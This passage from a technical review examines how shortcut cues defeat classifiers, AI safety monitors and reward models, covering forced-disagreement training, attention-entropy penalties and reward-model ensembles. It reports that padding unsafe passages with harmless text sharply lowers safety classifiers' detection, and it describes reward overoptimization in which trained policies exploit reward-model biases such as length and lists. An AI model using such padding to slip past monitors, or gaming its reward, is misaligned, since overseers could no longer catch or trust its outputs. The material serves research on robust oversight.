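A further experiment shows that a developer must choose the network and the unlabeled data together. Benoit and colleagues split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and used this split as the true label. From earlier work they took two other ways of dividing the same images, one that is very easy for a simple fully connected network to learn and one that is very easy for a ResNet-18. They kept only training images on which all three divisions agree, so each network could fit the labels by using the division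 it learns easily as a shortcut.

They then built two sets of unlabeled images. In each set, one shortcut was always wrong and the other was right half the time.

| Shortcut that is always wrong on the unlabeled images | D-BAT with the fully connected network | D-BAT with ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The fully connected network's | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-18's | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT works when its first model learns a shortcut that always fails on the unlabeled data. Changing the network changes which shortcut the model learns, and therefore the relevant mix rate. If a developer rebuilt a monitor on a newer language model, unlabeled data that had worked before might no longer work.

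Benoit and colleagues compare their construction to an adversarial attack because they designed the data with full knowledge of each network's preferences. Their experiment proves that such reversals can happen, but not that they are common. The result was milder for a second pair of networks, in which a vision transformer still reached 68.1% on the set built against it. They also tested only D-BAT.

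### More hypotheses do not help much

Training more models is not a reliable hedge against these problems, because a set of rules can be very diverse and still contain nothing useful. Suppose the new data are four photographs, all of cows. One rule calls only photographs 1 and 2 cows, another only 1 and 3, and another only 1 and 4. Three more rules reverse these, and a seventh calls none of the photographs a cow. Any two of these seven rules agree on at most two photographs, but no rule is right on more than two.

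Benoit and colleagues prove that $N$ new inputs allow $2N-1$ such rules. The proof uses a construction from coding theory that exists, for example, whenever $N$ is a power of two. This is a worst case, and networks' answers aren't random. The researchers then trained pairs of fresh networks on the labels from each rule that D-BAT and DivDis had learned on CIFAR-10. The fresh networks agreed with each other on 81% to 82% of new images, compared with 83% for the true rule and 63% for random labels. Forced disagreement had produced orderly rules that networks learn easily, but they were still mostly the wrong rules, with 57% to 60% accuracy where guessing gives 50%.

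In the practical test, Benoit and colleagues took the second-best network for each method and dataset and increased the number of hypotheses from two to five. On Waterbirds, DivDis scored 49.4% with two hypotheses, 51.7% with three and 48.4% with five. D-BAT stayed at 57.1% because each model after the second scored about 45%. On Office-Home, the largest gain was 0.7 points. DivDis got worse with 64 heads, and the researchers suspect that averaging the penalty over all 2,016 pairs of heads makes it hard to optimize.

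Forced disagreement is difficult with two labels partly because, where two models already give opposite answers, a third has to agree with one of them. D-BAT's penalty therefore pushes the third model toward both labels at once on the inputs that matter.

Lee and colleagues had been more optimistic because they had shown that 20 DivDis heads could cover all the straight lines that fit the labels on their square. Those lines differ mainly in angle, while image classifiers can differ in far more ways. However, Teney and colleagues' gradient alignment penalty recovered more of the collage blocks with 96 models than with 8. The ceiling at two hypotheses may therefore be a defect of these two losses and not of training many models.

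### Setting a lower bound instead

Benoit and colleagues recommend methods that adapt to the unlabeled data. ACE partly does this through its lower bound on the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues compared D-BAT, DivDis, and ACE with bounds of 0.1 and 0.5 on six datasets, one of them text, in which the cues were completely correlated. They used mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and measured how accurately the two heads recovered both cues.

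DivDis again did best at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, which is useful confirmation from a separate group with larger networks. ACE with a bound of 0.5 beat every other method at mix rates of 0.5 and above, but did poorly below that. ACE with a bound of 0.1 was the best method at a mix rate of 0.1 and got worse as conflicts became more common. (Aligned AI, a company where two of the six authors work, paid for part of this research, and the paper describes ACE as "patent pending".)

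The failure at low mix rates follows from how ACE picks examples. Suppose there are 1,000 unlabeled examples and the cues conflict on 100 of them, 50 in each direction. With a bound of 0.5, ACE must select 250 examples for each direction. Even if it ranks all the examples perfectly, 400 of the 500 it selects will be ones on which the heads should agree. Raising the bound gradually from zero during training reduced this damage considerably, but a bound of 0.5 remained a poor choice at low mix rates.

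Setting the bound too low is safer but wastes information. If the cues always conflict and the bound is 0.1, two heads can bring the loss to zero by disagreeing on a tenth of the examples, whatever they do on the rest.

Daniels and colleagues proved that the correct pair of heads has the lowest possible ACE loss when the bounds hold, a property they call "proper scoring". They acknowledge that this is a weak requirement. Many wrong pairs may have the same loss. Ordinary training also meets the requirement, because two heads that use different cues fit the labels as well as two heads that use the same one.

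### Waterbirds with some exceptions left in

Daniels and colleagues' comparison used the original Waterbirds, in which about 5% of the training birds appear against the wrong background. The unlabeled data had a mix rate of about 0.5, which suits DivDis and makes 0.5 the right bound. The table gives worst-group accuracy in identifying the bird, with the spread between runs. In the last column, one head learned from background labels instead of bird labels.

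| Method | Bird labels only | Bird and background labels |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 70.9% ± 2.3 | 75.6% ± 7.0 |
| DivDis | 67.7% ± 8.1 | 66.9% ± 3.2 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 53.9% ± 12.8 | 54.3% ± 8.8 |
| Ordinary training | 51.1% ± 10.2 | Not tested |
| D-BAT | 33.1% ± 23.4 | 50.3% ± 5.4 |

With bird labels only, the difference between ACE and DivDis is well within the spread. ACE with a bound of 0.1 barely improved on ordinary training, although 0.1 is a valid lower bound here.

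D-BAT's result depends partly on tuning. Daniels and colleagues gave its penalty a weight of 0.15 on Waterbirds, while Pagliardini and colleagues had chosen 0.0001 after tuning on labeled data like the test data. Daniels and colleagues deliberately avoided using such labels because a developer might not have them. Their comparison is a fair test of D-BAT under that constraint, but it understates how well D-BAT can perform when such labels are available.

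### Guessing the mix rate from the loss

Daniels and colleagues propose a way to choose the bound without labels from the new data. ACE averages its loss over the selected examples, so the loss should stay roughly constant as the bound rises, until the bound passes the true mix rate and ACE starts selecting examples on which the cues agree.

Suppose the cues conflict on 200 of 1,000 examples, half in each direction, and two correct heads are 99% confident in their answers. The loss is about 0.02 on a real conflict and about 4.6 on an example where the heads agree but ACE requires disagreement. With a bound of 0.1 or 0.2, ACE can select only real conflicts, so the average loss is about 0.02. With a bound of 0.3, a third of the selected examples are not real conflicts, and the average loss rises to about 1.55.

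Real heads change during training, which pushes them to disagree on the extra examples. If they learn an irrelevant feature that lets them do so, the jump shrinks or disappears. In the experiments, the loss was a very strong signal of the mix rate on the artificial image datasets and a moderate one on Waterbirds and CelebA.

A developer must also decide how large a rise is too large. Daniels and colleagues trained ACE with many different bounds, fitted a smooth curve to the validation losses, and took the highest bound whose loss was in the lowest 20%. They chose this cutoff after looking at the true mix rates and test results, and they call it ad hoc. Nobody has shown that it works on datasets where those are unknown, which are the only datasets where a developer would need it.

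The validation loss was more reliable for choosing other settings, such as when to stop training. For ACE, it predicted test accuracy almost perfectly. Lee and colleagues had reported that DivDis can be tuned using only accuracy on held-out labeled data. Daniels and colleagues found that this accuracy did not predict test accuracy under complete correlation, where a head that uses the spurious cue also does perfectly on held-out labeled data.

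### Rare conflicts

Monitors are likely to face low mix rates. Suppose a monitor for hacking requests was trained on data in which every harmful message used the vocabulary of software exploits and no harmless message did. Suppose also that, of 10,000 messages from real use, 100 are harmful and use this vocabulary, and 400 are harmless questions from security staff that also use it. The two cues conflict only on those 400 messages, so the mix rate is 4%.

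The developer wants one head that detects harm and one that detects vocabulary, and both should flag the 100 harmful messages. DivDis pushes the heads toward independence, but independent heads would both flag only about 5 messages, so the penalty pushes them to disagree on nearly all the harmful ones. D-BAT pushes them to disagree on all 9,600 messages where the cues agree. ACE with a bound of 2% does better, but only if the developer also knows that the conflicts all run in one direction. The version that assumes an even split would select 100 messages as harmful without the vocabulary, although the data contains no such messages. In Daniels and colleagues' experiments, the even split worked better on balanced datasets, and pooling the two directions worked better on unbalanced ones.

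A lower bound on the conflict rate is much easier to supply than an exact rate, which gives ACE an advantage over D-BAT and DivDis. A developer who labeled 200 random messages for both cues and found 20 conflicts could be fairly confident that the true rate was above 7%. But labeling messages for both cues requires knowing the spurious cue. For a shortcut that nobody has noticed, the only bound certain to hold is zero, which turns ACE back into ordinary training. The Waterbirds result also suggests that a cautious bound can lose most of the benefit.

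Very rare conflicts also pose a practical problem for ACE because it selects examples separately within each training batch. Daniels and colleagues used batches of 64 unlabeled images, and the pooled version of ACE always selects at least one image per batch. If the cues conflict on one example in a thousand, about 94% of batches contain no conflict, and in those batches the pooled version trains the heads to disagree on an example where they should agree. Larger batches would help, but the experiments did not test mix rates below one in ten.

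## Trials on text: penalties that spread attention

Penalties that spread attention need only the labeled data, whereas forcing models to disagree also requires unlabeled data on which the cues conflict. Researchers developed the penalties on text, for classifiers that detect hate speech, while most tests of forced disagreement have used images. The penalties are meant to make a model draw on more of a text, so that it depends less on any single word.

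### Measuring how widely a model attends

A transformer represents each token as a vector and updates these vectors layer by layer. In self-attention, each token's vector produces a query, a key and a value. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ depends on how well the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)},$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The weights for token $i$ add up to 1. The layer averages the values using these weights and adds the result to the token's vector. Each layer contains several heads, which do this in parallel with their own queries, keys and values.

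The usual formula for attention entropy, given for example in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026), is

$$H_i=-\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij}.$$

It is zero when the token attends to a single token and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when the token attends evenly to $n$ tokens. The penalty described below uses a variant that averages the weights over heads and then applies the exponential normalization again. The table compares the two for a text of five tokens.

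| Attention weights | Usual entropy | Entropy in the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All on one token | 0 | 1.50 |
| 0.6 on one token, 0.1 on each of the others | 1.23 | 1.59 |
| 0.2 on each token | 1.61 | 1.61 |

The second normalization flattens the weights before the entropy is taken, so even the most concentrated attention scores close to the maximum.

### A penalty for hate-speech classifiers

Hate-speech classifiers often react to identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "woman", whatever the rest of the sentence says. One cause is that researchers collect the training data by searching for keywords, so these terms appear mostly in hateful posts. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, tried to prevent this without naming the terms. They trained BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters, to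 minimize

$$L_C-\alpha\sum_{\ell}H^{\ell},$$

where $L_C$ is the classification loss, $H^{\ell}$ is the average attention entropy over all tokens in layer $\ell$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The experiments used three sets of social-media posts, each with 4,000 to 5,100 training examples: misogyny in English, misogyny in Italian, and a broader English collection called MLMA. The bias tests used artificial sentences that put each identity term into hateful and harmless templates equally often, so the term alone doesn't predict the label. The table gives two kinds of area under the ROC curve on these sentences, as percentages. The first measures how well the classifier separates hateful from harmless sentences that mention the same term. The second compares harmless sentences that mention the term with hateful ones that don't, so a low value means the term triggers false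 alarms. The table also gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on real test posts.

| Dataset | Same term, BERT | Same term, with penalty | False alarms, BERT | False alarms, with penalty | F1, BERT | F1, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny, English | 71.0 | 80.1 | 66.6 | 75.2 | 69.6 | 70.9 |
| Misogyny, Italian | 47.3 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 48.7 | 81.6 | 83.3 |
| MLMA | 69.4 | 74.3 | 67.1 | 71.3 | 64.7 | 83.1 |

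On the English datasets, the penalty improved both bias measures by four to nine points. In Italian, both classifiers did slightly worse than guessing on the templates, although they did well on real posts. The 18-point gain in F1 on MLMA is less impressive than it looks, because 88% of those posts are hateful and a classifier that called every post hateful would score about 82. On the MLMA templates, where half the sentences are hateful, the penalty lowered F1 from 50.2 to 40.1, close to the 33.3 that a classifier would score by calling every sentence hateful.

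The best argument for the entropy penalty is that it doesn't need a list of identity terms. Another penalty, which reduces the importance of listed terms, raised the same-term score to 78.1 on the English misogyny data. When Attanasio and colleagues removed "woman" and "women" from its list of 24 terms, the score fell to 68.6, below that of ordinary BERT.

It is less clear that the entropy term caused the gains. With the chosen strength of 0.01 and BERT's twelve layers, moving from fully concentrated to fully even attention in a 30-token post lowers the total loss by only 0.0036. That is about the classification loss on a post that the model labels correctly with 99.6% confidence. Such a weak term could matter mainly late in training, when the classification loss is near zero. The researchers also trained the penalized model for a fixed 20 passes through the data, but stopped training ordinary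 BERT once its validation loss stopped improving. Ten runs took 22 hours with the penalty and 7 without it, and the researchers report that computing the penalty takes little time, so some of the benefit may come from longer training.

Attention entropy can also be useful without a penalty. Attanasio and colleagues trained BERT in the ordinary way and listed the words with the lowest average entropy. Besides slurs, the lists included "girls", "shut", "trying" and "okay". These words were fairly rare but often strongly associated with the hateful label. For example, 96% of the posts containing "shut" were hateful. Such a list could suggest unsuspected cues to test, although low entropy doesn't prove that a classifier depends on a word.

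### Lowering entropy can help too

In *Should We Attend More or Less?*, Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023) tested whether wider attention is fairer in general. They trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, to detect sexist or toxic comments. After training, they multiplied the query–key scores in every layer by a constant $\beta$. Values below 1 make attention more even, and values above 1 concentrate it. They chose the $\beta$ that most improved fairness on validation data while lowering ranking performance by less than 3%.

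Their fairness measure, demographic parity, is 1 minus the change in the share of template sentences that the classifier flags when the gendered words are swapped. For example, a classifier that flags 30% of the original sentences and 34% of the swapped ones scores 0.96. The table gives the percentage change in this score relative to ordinary training, with the spread over five runs, and includes the researchers' own trial of the entropy penalty.

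| Dataset and model | Best direction for entropy | Change from rescaling after training | Change from entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, BERT | Higher | +1.87 ± 0.86 | −3.30 ± 2.68 |
| Twitter, RoBERTa | Lower | +0.94 ± 0.68 | −0.19 ± 1.03 |
| Wikipedia, BERT | Higher | +2.72 ± 0.73 | −1.46 ± 1.04 |
| Wikipedia, RoBERTa | Lower | +2.32 ± 0.77 | +0.27 ± 0.37 |
| Jigsaw, BERT | Higher | +2.28 ± 0.17 | −0.08 ± 0.49 |
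| Jigsaw, RoBERTa | Higher | +0.60 ± 0.64 | −0.41 ± 0.93 |

Raising attention entropy worked best in four cases and lowering it in two. Zayed and colleagues explain that spreading attention over more words helps if the few words a model already attends to are stereotyped, but can bring in more bias if they are not. A developer would have to know whether those words are stereotyped before choosing to raise or lower entropy.

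The entropy penalty improved fairness in only one of six cases, and by less than the spread between runs. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because the datasets and measures differ. Also, a classifier that ignored the text entirely would get a perfect score on demographic parity. As $\beta$ approached zero, parity rose while the models became less accurate.

Oddly, imposing more even attention on BERT after training made it fairer, but encouraging more even attention during training did not. This may be because a network trained with the penalty can adjust its other weights to keep using the same words, while a finished network cannot.

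Bonaldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2023), in *Weigh Your Own Words*, tried the entropy penalty on GPT-2, which they trained to write replies to hate speech. Human raters scored how specific the replies were on a five-point scale. When the hate targeted a group missing from the training data, the penalty raised the score from 2.18 to 2.26 with one way of generating text and from 2.10 to 2.29 with another. For groups in the training data, the score fell from 2.62 to 2.45 with the first method and hardly changed with the second. A different penalty, which directs a fixed share of attention to words from a list, also made replies about unfamiliar groups more specific. Spreading attention may therefore matter less than moving it away from where ordinary training puts it.

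### Why even attention can still serve a single cue

Suppose one head gives the value 1 to any identity term and 0 to every other word. In a five-word sentence with one such term, perfectly even attention produces an average of 0.2, and in a sentence without one it produces 0. A later layer can restore the original signal by multiplying this average by five. The classifier is then still a keyword detector even though its attention entropy is as high as possible, because the penalty acts only on the attention weights and the cue is in the values.

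The weights are even harder to interpret deeper in the network. After the first layer, each token's vector contains information from other tokens, so a head that attends to "the" may be collecting information about "Muslim". Information can also bypass attention, because each layer adds its result to the existing vector instead of replacing it. A cue such as an agreeable tone may be spread over the whole text, so attending to more words could strengthen its effect.

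Zayed and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about how far attention weights explain a model's output, and a later experiment shows why this matters for training penalties. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) took the opposite approach to the entropy penalty, training one attention head in BERT to concentrate on the words that people had marked as the reason for a label. A measure of overlap between attended and marked words rose from 0.130 to 0.539.

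Removing the words the new classifier attended to changed its predictions by 0.417, compared with 0.447 for ordinary BERT. The change should have been larger if the classifier had come to depend more on those words. Bias results were mixed, with the same-term measure falling from 0.762 to 0.714 and a measure of missed hate speech improving from 0.757 to 0.835. The penalty clearly moved attention in that head, but there is little sign that it changed what the classifier relied on.

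*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* spreads reliance in another sense.

A 2025 method switches off random attention heads while a language model learns to refuse harmful requests, so that refusal doesn't depend on just a few heads. This makes the refusals harder to disable, but several heads can still respond to the same cue.

### When wide attention hides the evidence

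Some monitors already spread their attention too widely. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 safety classifiers on short unsafe passages placed inside harmless Wikipedia text. As the texts grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of unsafe texts they caught fell by 50 percentage points on average, while their accuracy on safe texts fell by only about one point.

Length alone accounted for less than half of the drop in detection. Detection fell by 18 points when copies of the unsafe passage filled the added space, compared with 51 points for harmless filler. In six classifiers examined more closely, harmless filler cut the attention on the unsafe passage to between a fifth and a third of its original level. Perfectly even attention would lower it further, giving a 50-word passage 0.15% of the weight in a 32,768-word text.

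Chen and colleagues also changed the attention weights directly. In the heads that best picked out unsafe passages, multiplying the attention on the passage by eight raised detection by 6.4 points, while doing the same in randomly chosen heads did not help. Attention weights therefore affect the output, at least in some heads. Sharpening attention in those heads, which doesn't require knowing where the passage is, raised the average score on five benchmarks by 13 points. Splitting the text into chunks and flagging the whole text if any chunk looked unsafe gained 22 points but took more computation.

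Neither remedy involves retraining. The researchers did not test an entropy penalty, but their results suggest that it could harm a monitor that has to find a single dangerous sentence in a long transcript.

### Copying attention patterns into a reward model

*Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (Zang, 2025) uses "attention hacking" to mean that misplaced attention distorts a reward model's score. Zang trained a reward model on a standard set of human preferences, divided each prompt and response into ten equal stages, and measured how attention accumulated across them. Attention grew steadily in sequences the model judged correctly, but jumped in the later stages of those it judged incorrectly. Hiding the text from the beginning onwards hardly affected accuracy until more than 80% was hidden, when accuracy fell sharply.

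These measurements don't show that misplaced attention caused the errors. Both responses in a pair follow the same prompt, so hiding the beginning mostly removes text they share. Zang attributes the pattern partly to causal attention, in which tokens cannot attend to later tokens. This keeps the vectors of earlier tokens from reflecting what comes later, but the score comes from the last token, which can attend to everything before it. Zang is also concerned that the model processes the two responses separately, so neither can attend to the other.

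Interaction distillation addresses both restrictions with a teacher, a smaller model that has learned to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. The method has three steps:

1. The teacher processes the preferred and rejected sequences joined together, which gives attention weights within each sequence and between the two.
2. The reward model processes the sequences separately. Its queries and keys are then combined to calculate the attention it would have had if it had processed them together.
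3. A penalty on the difference between the two sets of weights in the last layer is added to the usual preference loss.

This makes training about 5% slower and adds no computation to scoring. The simulated attention is used only to compute the penalty. After training, the reward model still scores each response separately with causal attention, so any benefit must come from changes to its internal representations.

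With an eight-billion-parameter reward model, average accuracy on six tasks unlike the training data rose from 64.8% to 68.1%, compared with 66.9% for the best rival method. The largest gain was in reasoning, from 61.4% to 67.2%. Zang also used the reward models to train language models and had GPT-4o compare their answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4o rated the answer produced with the new reward model better than the one produced with the ordinary reward model in 61% to 66% of comparisons.

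When the teacher had not been trained on sentence pairs, the reward model's average accuracy on two of the six tasks was 56.5%, about the same as an ordinary reward model's 56.7%. That teacher also attends in both directions and across both responses, so broad attention alone cannot explain the gain. The reward model seems to benefit from what the teacher has learned about comparing sentences.

### Preserving general features during reward training

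A different penalty acts on the hidden states, the vectors from which a reward model computes its score. Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's output layer, which predicts the next token, with a randomly initialized layer that produces a score. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, argue that training through this random layer can distort useful features the language model already had. They keep the old output layer beside the new one and minimize

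$$(1-\alpha)L_{\text{reward}}+\alpha L_{\text{text}}.$$

The first term is the preference loss. In the simplest version, the second term trains the old layer to give the preferred response a high probability. Both layers use the same hidden states, so those states must remain useful for generating text.

The second term is derived by assuming an opponent, a language model trained to get high scores without moving far from its starting point. The best such opponent has an exact formula in terms of the reward, and substituting that formula turns the two-player problem into an ordinary loss with text-generation terms. The practical method drops the exact link between opponent and reward, so the derivation motivates the penalty but doesn't guarantee that it works.

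Yang and colleagues trained reward models with two billion parameters on either 400,000 or 40,000 comparisons. They tested the models on new comparisons from the same source and on two other collections, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench.

| Training comparisons and method | Same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000, hidden states frozen | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000, ordinary | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
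| 400,000, ensemble of three | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| 400,000, text-generation penalty | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000, ordinary | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000, ensemble of three | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| 40,000, text-generation penalty | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

The penalty helped more on the outside collections than on the original source, as expected if it preserves general features. On both outside collections, a model trained with the penalty on a tenth of the data beat a model trained without it on the full dataset. Freezing the hidden states gave the worst results, so the original features needed some adaptation.

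On RewardBench, a broader benchmark, the two-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 68.2% to 70.8%, slightly below the ensemble's 71.0%. Its reasoning score did not improve. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 comparisons gained much more, rising from 68.2% to 78.4%.

The researchers also used best-of-n selection with up to 405 responses. They measured true quality with a separate reward model, which had supplied the training labels. With seven-billion-parameter reward models, the selected responses reached a quality score of about 1.5 with the penalty and 0.5 without it. The researchers also trained language models by reinforcement learning. With ordinary reward models, quality soon began to fall while the scores those models gave kept rising, whereas with the penalty both rose together.

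Yang and colleagues suggest that the penalty keeps reward models from overfitting to spurious features, but these experiments don't isolate any particular cue. Hidden states that are good for generating text probably also encode length, and nothing in the loss prevents the scoring layer from using it.

### The test that is still missing

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to train a reward model or an AI monitor with an attention penalty and then test it on data where a known cue no longer predicts the label. The identity-term templates come closest, but they test classifiers of human posts. Zang's evaluations use new data but don't control which cues changed.

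Such a test is feasible, since Lu and colleagues ran a similar one on a penalty that does not involve attention. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt's intent from a candidate answer, and used the reconstruction error to regularize the reward model. They then rewrote answers to be longer or slightly off-topic, and reported that the reward model was robust to both changes.

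To test an attention penalty, a researcher could build preference data in which the better answer is longer in 99 pairs out of 100, then test on pairs where the better answer is shorter. For a probe with its own attention weights, the planted cue could be a trigger word instead of length. The researcher would need to train for the same amount of time with and without the penalty, use several random seeds, and include a version of the penalty that lowers attention entropy instead of raising it. They should also record attention entropy, so that if the penalty doesn't help, they can tell whether it failed to spread attention or spread it without benefit.

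## Reward-model ensembles under optimization

Averaging several reward models, like taking a majority vote over several cues, helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. Researchers test how far this holds for real reward models by optimizing responses against an ensemble's combined score and tracking the quality of those responses.

### A large model in place of human judgment

Tracking quality this way would take a very large number of human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that cost with a synthetic design that many later experiments have copied:

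1. A large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgment, and its score counts as true quality.
2. The gold model labels pairs of responses.
3. Smaller reward models, called proxies, learn from those labels.
4. Best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning raises a proxy's score while the researchers record the gold score.

They measure the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which grows as the distribution of responses moves away from the original policy's. For best-of-n selection it is about $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or 3.2 for $n=64$. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n selection closely follows

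$$d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. Beyond that point, where overoptimization begins, the proxy score continues to rise while the gold score falls. Reinforcement learning needs a larger KL divergence than best-of-n selection to reach either stage, but Gao and colleagues found a similar relation between proxy and gold scores for both.

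*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in gold score grew roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. More comparisons therefore support more optimization, but the benefit grows slowly. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of the logarithm by only 11%.

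The synthetic design leaves out one source of shared error in ensembles, the biases of human raters. If raters favor long answers, every member of an ensemble trained on their labels could learn that bias and so share the error. In the synthetic design, the gold model is correct by definition, so if it favors long answers, a proxy that learns to do the same has made no error. Proxies can still share errors that come from their pretraining or from gaps in the data.

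### Three ways to combine scores

Let $r_1,\dots,r_J$ be the scores that $J$ reward models give a response, and $\bar r$ their mean. Worst-case aggregation uses the lowest score, $\min_j r_j$. Variance-penalized aggregation lowers the mean when the members disagree:

$$\bar r-\lambda\,\frac1J\sum_j (r_j-\bar r)^2 .$$

The table applies each rule to three invented answers, with $\lambda=0.5$.

| Answer | True quality | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
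|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Bad answer that one model overrates | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 | 1.2 | 0 | −1.68 |
| Bad answer that all models overrate | 0 | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

Of the first two answers, the mean ranks the bad one higher, while the two conservative rules rank the good one higher. All three rules rank the third answer highest.

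The conservative rules also need scores on a common scale. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between two scores, so adding any constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change the loss. If one member scored every response to a prompt ten points lower than the others, it alone would determine the minimum. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues add a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

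### Large gains under the gold model

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data, which differed only in data order and in the random starting weights of the output layer that produces the score. Because human annotators often disagree, the researchers ran the experiments both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels reversed.

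The 44-million-parameter proxy reward models selected the best of up to 12,500 responses. All three rules for combining an ensemble's scores (mean, worst-case and variance-penalized) improved the final gold score over a single reward model's, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Worst-case and variance-penalized selection showed no overoptimization, but selection by the mean did when the labels were noisy.

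With noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensemble's selection higher than a single reward model's in about 58% of comparisons, whichever rule the ensemble used. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the win rate was 72% for the mean and 74% for the variance penalty. Ensembling still helped when the reward models were almost as large as the policy, and most of the benefit came from having several members rather than from the conservative rule.

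The rule mattered more in reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, disagreement among the members rose about two and a half times when the policy trained against their mean, but only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. The policy trained against the mean evidently moved towards responses that some members overrated. Neither conservative rule eliminated overoptimization alone, but each did when combined with a KL penalty of strength 0.01, without notably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times stronger, which clearly lowered the final gold score.

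Ensembles of four reward models did about as well as ensembles of five, and noticeably better than ensembles of three. A member's validation loss did not predict whether it would lead to overoptimization, so training several reward models and keeping the one with the lowest loss would not have been a reliable way to avoid the problem.

A gold score can miss factual errors like those in the paper's sample answers, because it reflects only the errors that the gold model can recognize. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained against a single reward model produced a long, repetitive paragraph. Coste and colleagues describe the answers from the conservative methods as strong, and these do read better, but they variously place the same airport 10.7, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles away.

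### Different pretraining helps, but some errors remain

Eisenstein and colleagues trained most of their reward models on human preferences. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times per task. This gave them 25 reward models for each task and size, so they could compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model.

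The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they diverged when they were used to choose among many responses. Two models with three billion parameters and the same pretraining chose the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases, while two with different pretraining did so in 26%.

The table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts, as judged by a larger reward model. The last two columns give the average score after reinforcement learning with two strengths of KL penalty.

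| Reward model | Win rate over original policy, best of 64 (3 billion parameters) | Score, KL penalty 0.03 (770 million parameters) | Score, KL penalty 0.01 (770 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 85.3% | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Mean of five, same pretraining | 87.3% | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Mean of five, different pretraining | 90.0% | 1.85 | 2.04 |

Weakening the KL penalty, which allows more optimization, lowered quality for the single model and for the ensemble with shared pretraining, but raised it for the ensemble with different pretraining. With 220-million-parameter reward models, however, the weaker penalty lowered quality for all three.

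One of their examples of a shared error concerns a chat assistant trained to be helpful. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble of differently pretrained models, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Training against individual members had the same effect for three of the five. Because lists did not predict the label, a developer checking the data for spurious cues would probably have missed them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that suppressing one bias can redirect optimization to another, so even noticing and correcting the problem might not be enough.

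In other tests, summaries doubled in length when models were trained for quality, and became short and left out numbers when models were trained for factual accuracy. Ensembles helped least on the factual-accuracy task. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that all the reward models for that task rewarded the same simple strategy of writing very little.

One proposed explanation for why reward-model ensembles can fail under optimization is that their members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data, and reinforcement learning moves the policy into such regions. Members tend to disagree instead on examples near the boundary between good and bad responses, where small differences in training change how a response is judged.

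More recently, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same failure with accuracy on math problems as the measure of quality. It trained a language model against the combined judgment of several evaluators. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but late in training accuracy fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical account of when adding members helps. If the members' errors average out to zero, the gold reward of a model aligned to an ensemble of $n$ members approaches the best achievable value at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. If the members share a bias, adding more of them produces a model aligned to the biased reward.

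### A penalty that forces the members apart

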